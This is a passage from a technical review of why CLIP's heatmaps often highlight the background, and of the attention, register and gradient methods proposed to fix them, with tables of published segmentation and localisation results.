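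| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |

The problem is hard to see in the IoU figures for the same maps. On VOC 2012, all five encoders have a mean IoU between 17.2% and 18.1%, and on ImageNet-S50 they differ by at most 0.4 points. In an earlier paper, the group picked the best threshold for each image. For an inverted map, the best threshold is often one that highlights nearly the whole image, so these figures are probably close to the minimum possible with per-image thresholds.

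Whether the object or the background scores higher in a CLIP similarity map depends on how the map is computed, as Li and colleagues' comparison on VOC 2012 shows. They nonetheless conclude that CLIP scores the background higher.

| Map | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch similarity | −27.88 | −19.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.76 | −14.51 |
| gScoreCAM | 33.69 | 1.59 |
| CLIP Surgery | 44.60 | 41.64 |

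For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's contrast was between 0.76% and 1.89% on all four datasets, so its maps barely separated object from background. For ViT-B/16, the contrast was negative on all four, from −11.05% to −18.91%. gScoreCAM combines channels of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer and can produce a map with strongly positive contrast, while the similarity map is computed from the attention pooling layer that follows. The inversion in ResNet-50 must therefore arise in the pooling layer or in how the similarity map is computed from it.

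### Turning the map upside down

The group had already tried the simplest repair in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Their method, RCLIP (reversed CLIP), replaces each value $M_p$ with $1-M_p$. This changes the sign of the contrast by construction, so only the IoU provides new evidence. For ResNet-50 on VOC 2012, the journal version reports that IoU rose from 17.78% to 41.17%. On COCO, which has more kinds of object, it rose from 10.53% to 21.87%.

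Reversing a map of pure noise would not improve it, so the original map must have contained information about where objects are, with the wrong sign. RCLIP also outperformed more elaborate methods. On ViT-B/16, it reached 37.36% on VOC 2012, compared with 30.64% for a relevance method that combines attention with gradients.

It is less clear that the flipped map finds the *named* object. Flipping a map that is bright around the edges produces a bright centre, which overlaps many objects whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues didn't compare RCLIP with a fixed central blob, the control that did well on ImageNet-v2. A map that separates objects in general from their surroundings would also score well in pictures with one main object. A better test would use pictures with two objects and check whether the flipped map moves from one to the other when the prompt names the other object.

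### Attention between unlike patches

Li and colleagues' first diagnosis is that attention in the late layers connects patches with different content. In an attention layer, each patch has a query $q_p$, a key $k_p$ and a value $v_p$, computed from its token with three different weight matrices. The output at patch $p$ is a weighted sum of all the values:

$$y_p=\sum_r A_{pr}\,v_r,\qquad A_{pr}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,q_p\cdot k_r)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\,q_p\cdot k_j)}$$

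Here $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The repair keeps the values but computes the weights from $v_p\cdot v_r$ instead of $q_p\cdot k_r$. Each patch then attends mostly to itself and to patches with similar values.

Two patches are enough to see how attention could invert a map. Suppose the value at a dog patch has a similarity of 0.3 with "dog" and the value at a sky patch has 0.1. If each patch gives a weight of 0.8 to the other and 0.2 to itself, the output at the dog patch has a similarity of 0.14 and the output at the sky patch has 0.26. The sky now looks more like a dog than the dog does. With a weight of 0.9 on itself, each patch keeps its own content, and the similarities are 0.28 and 0.12. (The example leaves out the residual connection and the normalisation.)

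To show that this happens in CLIP, Li and colleagues took the patch with the highest similarity score in each image and measured the share of its attention that fell on the object. The share was low in most images with query-key attention and mostly high with value-value attention. The comparison is hard to interpret because the highest-scoring patch of an inverted map will often lie in the background. If that patch attends to other background patches, it is attending to patches similar to itself.

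*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* provides a cleaner test because it changes only the attention weights in the last layer. It then assigns each pixel the best-matching class and scores the segmentation by mean IoU over classes.

| Attention weights in the last layer | ViT-B/16 on VOC (%) | ViT-L/14 on VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original) | 13.35 | 6.48 |
| Query-query | 33.21 | 6.11 |
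| Key-key | 21.33 | 5.02 |
| Value-value | 45.27 | 24.55 |

This strongly supports the value-value repair, but not all the reasoning behind it. Li and colleagues argue that attention goes wrong because queries and keys come from different weight matrices, so comparing vectors from the same matrix should fix it. But on ViT-L/14, comparing queries with queries or keys with keys was slightly worse than the original query-key comparison. Similarity between values seems to matter more than using a single matrix.

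Zhou and colleagues, who introduced MaskCLIP, the forerunner of these repairs, in 2021, gave a reason why the original weights fail. In a convolutional CLIP, the pooling layer uses only one query during training, computed from the average of all positions. Queries from individual positions don't affect the score, so training never adjusts what they attend to. The same is true of patch queries in the last layer of a vision transformer, where only the class token's query counts. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the values. They had first tried fine-tuning a segmentation network that started from CLIP's weights, but it did poorly on classes missing from the fine-tuning data.

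Li and colleagues compared CLIP Surgery with MaskCLIP on segmentation, running MaskCLIP without its post-processing. CLIP Surgery scored higher on all three datasets: 29.3% to 22.4% on PASCAL Context, 21.9% to 15.3% on COCO Stuff, and 31.4% to 22.7% on Cityscapes. Both methods use CLIP's value vectors, but CLIP Surgery also averages over similar patches and uses several layers.

### The second path

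Changing several layers at once creates a new problem, because every later layer then receives inputs unlike those it had in training. CLIP Surgery avoids this with a second path. The original network runs unchanged and produces its usual tokens $x_i$ at each layer $i$. From layer $d$ onwards, the software also applies value-value attention to those tokens and adds up the results:

$$\hat x=x_d+\sum_{i\ge d}g_i(x_i)$$

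Here $g_i$ is the value-value attention of layer $i$ with its output projection. The map comes from $\hat x$ and the match score from the original path. The second path leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Li and colleagues tested these choices with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context.

| Change | Score contrast (%) |
|---|---|
| None | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
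| Value-value attention in several layers, no second path | −7.73 |
| Several layers with a second path | 32.30 |
| Second path with feed-forward networks only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention only (full method) | 34.32 |

Changing only the last layer achieves about nine tenths of the total improvement, as expected if the main problem is that training never adjusted the patch queries. The starting layer $d$ hardly matters. Varying it between 1 and 10 on COCO changed the contrast by 0.42 points.

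Li and colleagues also argue that the feed-forward networks harm the model. They projected each network's output at the class token into the shared space and compared it with the names of classes in the image. The last network's output had a cosine similarity of 0.1231 with those names, lower than the finished image embedding has with the names of absent classes. But they plot only each network's similarity to the names of present classes. Showing that a network favours wrong answers would require comparing this with its similarity to the names of absent classes. A network that lowered every class's score equally would look just as bad on their measure without changing the ranking.

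### An earlier explanation from the same group

In 2022, Li and colleagues attributed the background-favouring maps to pooling. They kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained new linear projections on about 3 million image-text pairs, using a different way of pooling the patch tokens each time. The contrast was −13.86% with attention pooling, −4.11% with average pooling, and 16.67% with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each channel. They concluded that pooling by averages moves features between objects and the background, and called this "semantic shift".

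CLIP Surgery gives only weak direct evidence for the shift. For each channel, it identifies the patch whose value is closest to the pooled value. For medium-sized objects, changing the pooling moved this patch between object and background in about half of the 512 channels. But the patch closest to an average can be anywhere, and it need not have contributed more than the others.

The max pooling result still limits how much of the inversion attention can explain. These projections take the ordinary final patch tokens as input, after all the query-key mixing. If a new linear projection can turn the contrast positive, the mixing hasn't destroyed the location information. The inversion depends on applying a projection to patch tokens that CLIP's training fitted to the class token alone. Another test supports this. When the group replaced the image encoder with one that started from DINO, a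 model trained on images without text, the attention maps followed objects much better, but the similarity map in their example still favoured the background.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because CLIP's loss never compares a patch token with a text. Value-value attention makes the final patch tokens better suited to the existing projection, while max pooling trains a projection for the tokens as they are.

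### Later attention repairs

Most later methods also keep CLIP's weights unchanged and modify its last attention layer. SCLIP adds query-query and key-key similarities, and ClearCLIP uses query-query attention and drops the last layer's residual connection and feed-forward network. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes*, from October 2026, still starts from a version of the 2021–2023 repairs. It replaces the query and key projections in ResNet-50's pooling layer with the value projection.

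*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* changes the softmax instead. Softmax gives every patch some weight, so hundreds of irrelevant patches can add up to a large share. The paper replaces it with entmax, which sets low weights to exactly zero. With the original query-key attention on ViT-B/16, this raised the VOC score from 13.35% to 23.25%. With value-value attention, it lowered the score from 45.27% to 42.52%, because that attention was already concentrated on patches of the right class and entmax removed useful ones. Spread-out attention is thus part of the problem, but by itself it would explain a flat map better than an inverted one. If every patch took the same average of the whole image, attention would add the same vector to every patch.

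Segmentation with frozen CLIP features has improved steadily. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 44.0%, averaged over its datasets, without training or per-dataset tuning. Adding its changes to ClearCLIP and SCLIP improved them by 1.2 and 1.6 points. These gains are in segmentation quality, and the new maps don't have to follow the original match score to achieve them.

### Spots that appear for every prompt

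To find the source of the bright spots in scattered maps, Li and colleagues computed similarity maps for an empty text, which contains only start and end markers. The spots were still there. On PASCAL Context, the maps for classes in the image were also closer to the empty-text map than to a map of zeros.

The visual match is persuasive, but the comparison with a map of zeros is a weak test, because two unrelated maps with middling values would often be closer to each other than to that one. Comparing each map with the empty-text map of a different image would have been a stricter test. An empty text also has an embedding, so the spots may be patches that match text in general.

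Li and colleagues explain the spots by features that are redundant for any given class. Each class uses a few of the many features CLIP has learned, and the rest add noise. CLIP Surgery estimates this shared part by averaging over classes and subtracts it. Their procedure works channel by channel, but with all vectors scaled to length one it simplifies to

$$S_{p,c}=z_p\cdot\Big(t_c-\sum_{j}s_j\,t_j\Big)$$

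where $t_c$ is the embedding of class $c$ and the weights $s_j$ come from a softmax of the image's cosines with all the classes. The map for "dog" thus shows how much better a patch matches "dog" than it matches an average class. The weights are meant to give more influence to classes that are obviously present. With the multiplier of 2 that Li and colleagues use, a class whose cosine is 0.08 higher than another's gets only 17% more weight, so the result is close to a plain average.

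Suppose a corner patch has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with each of "dog", "cat" and "boat", while a patch on the dog has 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with the other two. In the original map for "dog", the corner is brighter than the dog. Subtracting each patch's unweighted average over the three classes leaves 0 for the corner and about 0.03 for the dog. When there is only one prompt, the software subtracts the patch's similarity to the empty text instead.

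On PASCAL Context, Li and colleagues tested each repair alone and both together:

| Repair on ViT-B/16 | Score contrast (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.73 | 15.76 |
| Subtraction only | −18.20 | 15.86 |
| New attention and second path | 31.15 | 43.47 |
| Both | 34.32 | 46.28 |

Subtraction alone left the map inverted, so the shared spots can't cause the inversion. Even the part of the map that distinguishes one class from the average class was higher on the background. The inverted signal therefore contains something specific to the prompt, which also resolves part of the doubt about RCLIP.

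The subtraction takes the same amount from every class at a given patch, and Li and colleagues say it therefore can't change which class scores highest in segmentation. But in the journal version they report that the segmentation score rises from 27.52% to 29.3% when they add the subtraction to the other repair. Rescaling each class's map before comparing the classes could produce this rise.

### Finding small objects from example photographs

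A method from October 2026 gives a better idea of how much location information frozen CLIP features contain. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, replaced the text with five photographs per class in which someone had outlined the object. They took the patch tokens of ViT-B/16 after the ninth of its twelve layers, averaged those on the objects into one vector and those on the backgrounds into another, and scored each patch of a new image by

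$$s_p=z_p\cdot(\mu_{\text{object}}-\mu_{\text{background}})$$

To get more patches on a small object, they cut the image into nine overlapping windows, enlarged each one, ran the encoder on it separately and averaged the maps where the windows overlapped. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every pixel of the object has a higher value than every pixel of the background. A random map would score roughly the object's share of the image, which was below 5% in their small-object tests.

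| Method, small objects | VOC (%) | COCO (%) | ADE20K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, whole image | 23.84 | 18.90 | 19.13 |
| CLIP Surgery, whole image | 37.06 | 26.01 | 22.41 |
| CLIP Surgery, nine windows | 50.76 | 36.08 | 30.63 |
| PCLM, whole image | 44.25 | 27.70 | 24.34 |
| PCLM, nine windows | 63.99 | 41.71 | 36.86 |

The windows account for much of the gain, and they help CLIP Surgery too. In a single pass, a small boat covers only a few patches, so some maps may be poor because they are too coarse. The comparison also favours PCLM because five outlined photographs contain more information about a class than its name does.

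Subtracting the background vector mattered even more. With the object vector alone, the nine-window score on VOC fell from 63.99% to 36.20%. Object and background patches evidently have a lot in common, and subtracting the common part reveals the object's location. Li and colleagues' subtraction does something similar with texts.

Ye and colleagues also show failures, including a picture with a chair at the edge of the frame. Precision fell from 59.42% with the whole image to 1.46% with nine windows, because a person's head and clothing scored higher than the chair. The method assumes that the object is in the picture, so the results don't show how it would respond if the object were absent.

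### Information present and information used

PCLM never uses the text encoder, so its accuracy shows that one can locate boats from CLIP's patch tokens, but not that the match score for "boat" depends on the patches where the boat is. Later layers process the ninth-layer tokens, but they may not use the direction that best separates boats from their surroundings.

The same objection applies to CLIP Surgery, because its map comes from a modified network. The map shows what the features contain, but the original score may depend on something else. Li and colleagues reply that they retrain nothing. They want to explain the original CLIP, and they argue that methods that add models, layers or fine-tuning defeat that purpose. They add that the second path preserves the model's original output.

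Their reply does establish that the information came from CLIP. No outside model or annotated outline supplied it, so the good maps must draw on what CLIP learned in training. But connecting the same weights differently produces a different function, and the output stays the same because the second path doesn't affect it. On PASCAL Context, the new attention raised the contrast from −16.73% to 31.15%, while accuracy at recognising which classes were in an image stayed at 47.09%. Since the scores are the same for two opposite maps, they can't show which map, if either, describes how CLIP reached its answer. There is no better reason to accept the original map as that description, since the final patch tokens of a vision transformer don't enter the score either, and *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) questions whether object patches need to match the object's name at all.

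MaskCLIP stays closer to the original calculation than CLIP Surgery does, at least for a convolutional CLIP. It compares the content vectors $c_p$ with the text but leaves out their attention weights $a_p$. Suppose one position has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and a weight of 0.001, and another has a similarity of 0.10 and a weight of 0.05. The first is three times as bright on MaskCLIP's map, but the second adds about seventeen times as much to CLIP's weighted sum. CLIP Surgery also mixes the values differently, adds up several layers and omits the feed-forward networks.

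Li and colleagues judged their heatmaps by comparing them with object outlines, but that comparison can't reveal this difference. The deletion and insertion tests that Zhao and colleagues applied to CLIP Surgery are better suited to revealing it.

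## Background patches that carry information about the whole image

In the CLIP Surgery experiments, some bright spots in the background remained even when the text was empty. They may come from a small number of patch tokens that no longer describe their own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) found such tokens while investigating a problem with DINOv2, the successor to DINO. An object-finding method called LOST worked well with DINO's features but poorly with DINOv2's, and DINOv2's attention maps had isolated peaks in the background.

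### Large tokens in plain regions

The tokens at these peaks had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the other patch tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, while 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. Of the six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them. Darcet and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. Both had them even in the Base size, which is smaller than any DINOv2 model that had them.

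The team compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first transformer layer and found that large tokens mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Large tokens were also more common near the edge of the image, where photographs tend to show background. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the Base size of OpenCLIP and got the same result in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They defined large tokens as the longest 2%, so their study doesn't show how common such tokens are in CLIP.

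### What the large tokens contain

Both groups trained linear models that took a single patch token as input. One model predicted the patch's position in the grid, another reconstructed its pixels, and a third predicted the class of the whole image.

| Information read from one token | DINOv2, ordinary | DINOv2, large | OpenCLIP, ordinary | OpenCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | 6.76 | 8.19 |
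| Average position error (in patches) | 0.79 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | 572.54 | 983.69 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 59.22 | 69.48 |

The reconstruction errors of the two models are on different scales. For DINOv2, every row supports the view that large tokens have lost local information and gained information about the whole image. The gain was much larger when the task required fine distinctions. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary token, 79.1% with a large token, and 87.3% with the class token.

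The position results for OpenCLIP are mixed, and less clear than the evidence from pixels and classes. Baxevanakis and colleagues count them as support, but predictions from large tokens were exactly right slightly more often than those from ordinary tokens. The wrong predictions were far off, and the average error was larger than the 5.35 patches from always guessing the centre. If OpenCLIP's large tokens also gather near the edges, guessing a few common positions could produce both the extra exact matches and the large average error.

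Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) disputes this. It split tokens into separate features and had a language model describe the patches where each feature was strongest. For large tokens, the descriptions were mostly about background structure and texture. But the descriptions are of the pixels at the patch's position, and large tokens sit on plain background, so the descriptions would mention background whatever the tokens had stored. This objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because a second analysis in CLIP's embedding space agreed with the descriptions.

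### From a large token to a bright spot

The model rescales all tokens to a similar length before each attention step, so it isn't obvious why large tokens should get more attention. *Bifocal* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of image tokens that multimodal language models process, attributes the extra attention to the tokens' direction. An image's large tokens point in a similar direction, and rescaling doesn't change it. The class token gives extra attention to any patch whose token points that way. The eight largest tokens made up 1.4% of the grid but received 17% to 22% of the class token's attention, and each got 14 to 19 times as much as an ordinary patch. *SinkPruner* (2026) also found that attention peaks coincide with large tokens in repetitive parts of the image.

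Attention then determines how much of a patch's content reaches the image embedding. *TraceCLIP* (2026) gives the contribution of patch $i$ through one attention layer as

$$C_i=W_{\text{proj}}\sum_h A_{0i}^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the patch token, LN the rescaling, $A_{0i}^{h}$ the class token's attention to the patch in head $h$, $W_{OV}^{h}$ the head's combined value and output matrices, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ CLIP's final projection. Comparing $C_i$ with the text embedding gives a heatmap. The gradient of the match score with respect to a patch's value vector also grows in proportion to the attention on that patch, so gradient-based maps can peak at the same position.

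Suppose an image has two dog patches and three sky patches, and one of the sky patches has become a storage patch. In an earlier layer, it took 80% of its content from the dog patches, and the other 20% is its original sky content. The dog patches score 0.30 for a match with "dog" and plain sky scores 0.05, so the storage patch scores 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

| Patch | Attention | Match with "dog" | Contribution | After rescaling the map |
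|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (each of two) | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary sky (each of two) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Storage patch in the sky | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 1 |

The map shows one bright spot in the sky and a nearly dark dog. By position, the dog patches account for 27% of the total contribution of 0.22. But 0.144 of the storage patch's 0.150 originally came from the dog, so by origin the dog accounts for 93%. (The example leaves out the residual connection and the final normalisation.)

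A test of whether the model relies on a patch can give different results depending on where the test intervenes. Deleting the storage token just before the last layer would remove about two thirds of the total, but painting over that piece of sky in the photograph might change almost nothing, because the model could store the same content in another plain patch.

The example assumes that the storage patch's value vector matches the text, which may not be true of CLIP. Darcet and colleagues saw background spots in maps made from OpenCLIP's queries and keys, but not in maps made from its values. They suggest that the value projection removes whatever makes these tokens large, though the evidence for this is only visual. If they are right, a patch can be very bright on an attention map while adding little to the match score. This would also help explain why MaskCLIP and other methods based on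 value vectors produce cleaner maps.

### Moving the spots

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large tokens of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network in layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at the largest token, and the neurons the team examined were also active at the other large tokens. The team took a small set of such neurons from the layers up to that point and set each one to its highest activation at a chosen patch and to zero everywhere else. The large token moved to that patch, and the class token's attention moved with it. Changing the same number of random neurons had no such effect. The team could also arrange large tokens in the shape of a heart. A peak in the attention map therefore need not reflect the pixels beneath it.

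They also tested whether a patch loses its local content when its token becomes large. Using OpenAI's original CLIP and about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on them, they moved the large tokens onto the words. This reduced the share of cases in which the words misled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the words with an average colour (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, because it shows the words stopped affecting CLIP's answer.

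### Registers with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The model learns their starting values during training and discards their outputs. When they trained new models with four registers, including a ViT-B/16 OpenCLIP, the large patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps.

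Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without training by adding one empty token and moving the large activations into it. The table compares both methods on OpenCLIP. The two groups used different training data, so only the change within each pair is informative.

| Measure on OpenCLIP (%) | No register | Trained registers | No register | Untrained register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy from class names | 59.9 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
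| Segmentation on ADE20k, mean IoU | 26.6 | 26.7 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Objects found by LOST on VOC 2007 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

Registers barely changed CLIP's accuracy and did little to improve the location information in its features. DINOv2 benefited far more: with trained registers, LOST's score on its features rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The OpenCLIP test with trained registers used value vectors, which already lacked the spots, and this may explain why the registers didn't help.

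The untrained register did improve OpenCLIP's last-layer attention maps when Jiang and colleagues used them to separate the main object from the background. Mean IoU rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. These maps do not depend on a prompt, so the improvement is in finding the main object, not an object named in a text.

### Stored content or a constant

An experiment in the appendix to Jiang and colleagues' paper suggests that CLIP doesn't need the information stored in its large tokens. Switching off the neurons that create these tokens lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The team then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged over the untrained register's keys and values in 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3% with no large tokens in any layer, even though the fixed keys and values contained no information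 about the image being classified.

So the model needs something to absorb attention, but for this task it can be the same for every image. The linear models can predict the image's class from a large token, but that doesn't mean later layers use this information. However, ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject, and a task with several objects might depend more on the content stored in large tokens.

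Two other studies of CLIP support the same conclusion. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the large tokens of CLIP's image encoder are very similar across different images. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) masked such tokens in the last layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14, and image retrieval improved slightly, with the strictest retrieval score on COCO rising from 35.33% to 37.47%. If the class token had depended on information from these tokens at that stage, masking them should have made retrieval worse.

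A token with nearly the same content in every image could also explain spots that appear for every prompt. It would match some texts slightly better than others, but its position would depend on where the image has a plain patch. Its content would come mostly from the model's weights, not from the dog or the sky.

### Why large tokens don't explain inverted maps

Large tokens are probably too rare to invert a map. If CLIP has about as many as DINOv2, a grid of 14 by 14 patches contains four or five. If an object covers 30% of the image, about 137 patches belong to the background. Raising five of them from the lowest value on a rescaled map to the highest would increase the background average by less than 4 percentage points, but the score contrast for ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012 was −19.86%. A few extreme values also compress the differences between all the other patches when the software rescales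 the map, which makes an inversion look weaker.

A test in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) gives no support to the idea that large tokens explain where the brightest spot falls. The test compared every patch token with the class token and counted how often the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object. For OpenCLIP's vision transformer, the rate was 39.8% without registers and 37.6% with them, even though registers had removed the large tokens. A convolutional OpenCLIP reached 53.9%. The test compares patches with the image's class token instead of a text, so it is only indirect evidence about maps for a named object.

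Shi and colleagues think the cause is a broader spread of information from the object into the background, which whole-image training and unrestricted attention make possible. When they restricted attention to small windows in all layers of a small classifier, the share of images in which the most similar patch lay on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

They also covered the patches most similar to the class token in photographs given to a ViT-B/16 classifier. Covering more than half of the image this way didn't reduce accuracy. This suggests that the classifier didn't need the background pixels, although the researchers interpret it as reliance on the background. The tokens at those patches resembled the class token because they held content from elsewhere in the image. Unlike storage in a few large tokens, this could affect enough patches to change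 a map's average.

Large tokens occur in DINOv2 and DeiT-III too, so they don't result from CLIP's contrastive loss. *The Explainability Illusion* found inverted patch maps in some ordinary classifiers as well as in CLIP. Registers have no consistent effect on whether a map favours the object. When the paper compared DINOv2 models with and without registers, registers raised the share of images in which the object scored higher than the background from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest model. In ViT-L, the smallest of the three sizes with large tokens, they lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1%.

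The appendix of *The Explainability Illusion* also tests whether token length caused the inversion in four ordinary classifiers. Replacing the class scores with cosines, which ignore length, left all four inverted. Object and background tokens also had similar average lengths, but these were measured after the final normalisation, which removes most differences in length, so they can't show whether the classifiers had large tokens before that step. CLIP's scores were cosines from the start, so length alone could not have inverted them. The study included no CLIP model with registers and didn't test whether the direction that large tokens share happens to match text embeddings.

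## Changing the layer, the weighting and the competing prompts in Grad-ECLIP and CLIP-ES

Two gradient methods can produce very different maps from the same CLIP weights, image and prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest pixel falls on the named object, on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM passed this test on 18.5% of the photographs, and Grad-ECLIP, the team's own method, passed on 89.0%. CLIP's training can't explain the difference, because both methods used the same weights.

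Grad-ECLIP first appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, and an extended version with a fuller derivation followed in 2025. It takes the gradient at a different layer and weights the patches differently. Another method, CLIP-ES, changes the score that the heatmap explains.

### From the class token back to the patches

In the last layer of a vision transformer, the attention step produces an output $o$ for the class token, and the residual connection adds it to the class token $x$ from the layer before. Zhao and colleagues write the image embedding as a projection $P$ of this sum and split it in two:

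$$u=P(x+o)\approx P(x)+P(o)$$

The incoming class token $x$ is itself the sum of an attention output and an earlier class token, so repeating the split gives one term for each layer. The split would be exact if $P$ were linear, but in CLIP a feed-forward network and a normalisation, both nonlinear, come between the sum and the embedding.

The attention output is a weighted sum of the value vectors $v_i$ of all positions:

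$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{C})}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{C})}$$

Here $q$ is the class token's query, $k_i$ is the key at position $i$ and $C$ is the number of channels. This step is exact for a layer with one attention head. The method then takes the gradient of the match score $s$ with respect to $o$ and uses it to approximate the score:

$$w=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o},\qquad s\approx w\cdot o=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot v_i),\qquad H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_i\,(w\cdot v_i)\big)$$

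The product $w\cdot v_i$ estimates whether the content of patch $i$ raises or lowers the score, and $a_i$ is the share of that content that reaches the class token. Grad-CAM averages a different gradient for every patch, which can cancel strong local effects. Grad-ECLIP avoids this because all patches feed into the vector $o$, which has only one gradient.

The approximation $w\cdot o$ has the same slope as the score but not the same value. If $P$ were linear and $o$ were its only input, $w\cdot o$ would be zero, because stretching $o$ doesn't change a cosine. The values of the map therefore don't add up to the score. Each one estimates how much the score would fall if the patch's value vector shrank a little while all attention weights stayed fixed. Painting over the patch in the photograph would also change its key, and therefore the attention weights.

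### Loosening the attention weights

Zhao and colleagues found that this formula gives poor maps. The softmax weights are extremely sparse, so a few patches light up and the rest of the image stays dark. They argue that important information may sit in several places while the softmax picks out only the largest similarity. They therefore replaced the weights $a_i$ with the similarities themselves, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

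$$\lambda_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i-\min_j q\cdot k_j}{\max_j q\cdot k_j-\min_j q\cdot k_j}$$

Suppose three patches have scaled similarities of 10, 8 and 2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, and the loosened weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The class token takes about seven times as much from the first patch as from the second, but the map weights the first patch only a third more heavily. With similarities of 10, 9.5 and 8, the softmax weights are more even, at 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, but the loosened weights are still 1, 0.75 and 0. So the loosened weights preserve the order of the patches but not how much more attention CLIP gives one patch than another.

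Setting every weight $\lambda_i$ to 1 in Grad-ECLIP gives a map closely related to MaskCLIP's. Both methods compare each patch's value vector with a direction. MaskCLIP uses the direction of the text embedding, while Grad-ECLIP uses the gradient, which also depends on the image embedding. MaskCLIP also scales every patch vector to the same length, so a patch with a long value vector doesn't count for more.

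### Deletion, insertion and localisation

The deletion and insertion tests used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with the true class name as the prompt. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy in per cent while the software removes or restores pixels in the order of each map. The last two columns come from the photographs with outlined objects. (The published differences sometimes deviate by 0.1 because of rounding.)

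| Heatmap on ViT-B/16 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 38.3 | 24.9 | −13.4 | 12.2 | 0.1 |
| Attention rollout | 40.8 | 28.0 | −12.8 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.2 | 26.8 | −7.4 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.5 | 33.4 | 4.9 | 40.4 | 24.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 31.2 | 38.3 | 7.0 | 57.6 | 34.7 |
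| Grad-ECLIP, no spatial weights | 25.4 | 37.2 | 11.8 | 83.6 | 33.1 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6 | 38.4 | 13.7 | 89.0 | 28.7 |

Most of the improvement over MaskCLIP remains without the loosened weights. With no spatial weights, the difference between insertion and deletion is 11.8 points, against 4.9 for MaskCLIP, and the loosened weights add 1.9. They matter more on COCO, in a test of how often CLIP retrieves the right photograph for a caption. The full method scored 3.3 points there and the version without weights scored 0.1, compared with 1.0 for MaskCLIP, −3.7 for CLIP Surgery and −6.9 for Grad-CAM.

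The team ran these tests on its own method, and the accompanying significance tests are weak. They pair the accuracies of two methods at each of the 100 steps and treat the pairs as independent observations. But each step's image contains all the earlier deletions, so neighbouring accuracies are nearly the same measurement. The sizes of the differences are more informative. On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP's deletion score is 3.9 points better than that of MaskCLIP, its closest competitor. On COCO, it is only 0.7 points better when CLIP retrieves the photograph for a caption, and 0.3 points worse when CLIP retrieves the caption for a photograph.

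CLIP Surgery ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion in the ImageNet test but is clearly worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery's maps giving nearly the same high value to the whole object. Deletion then removes pixels from all over the object in no useful order, and the most important ones may remain for many steps.

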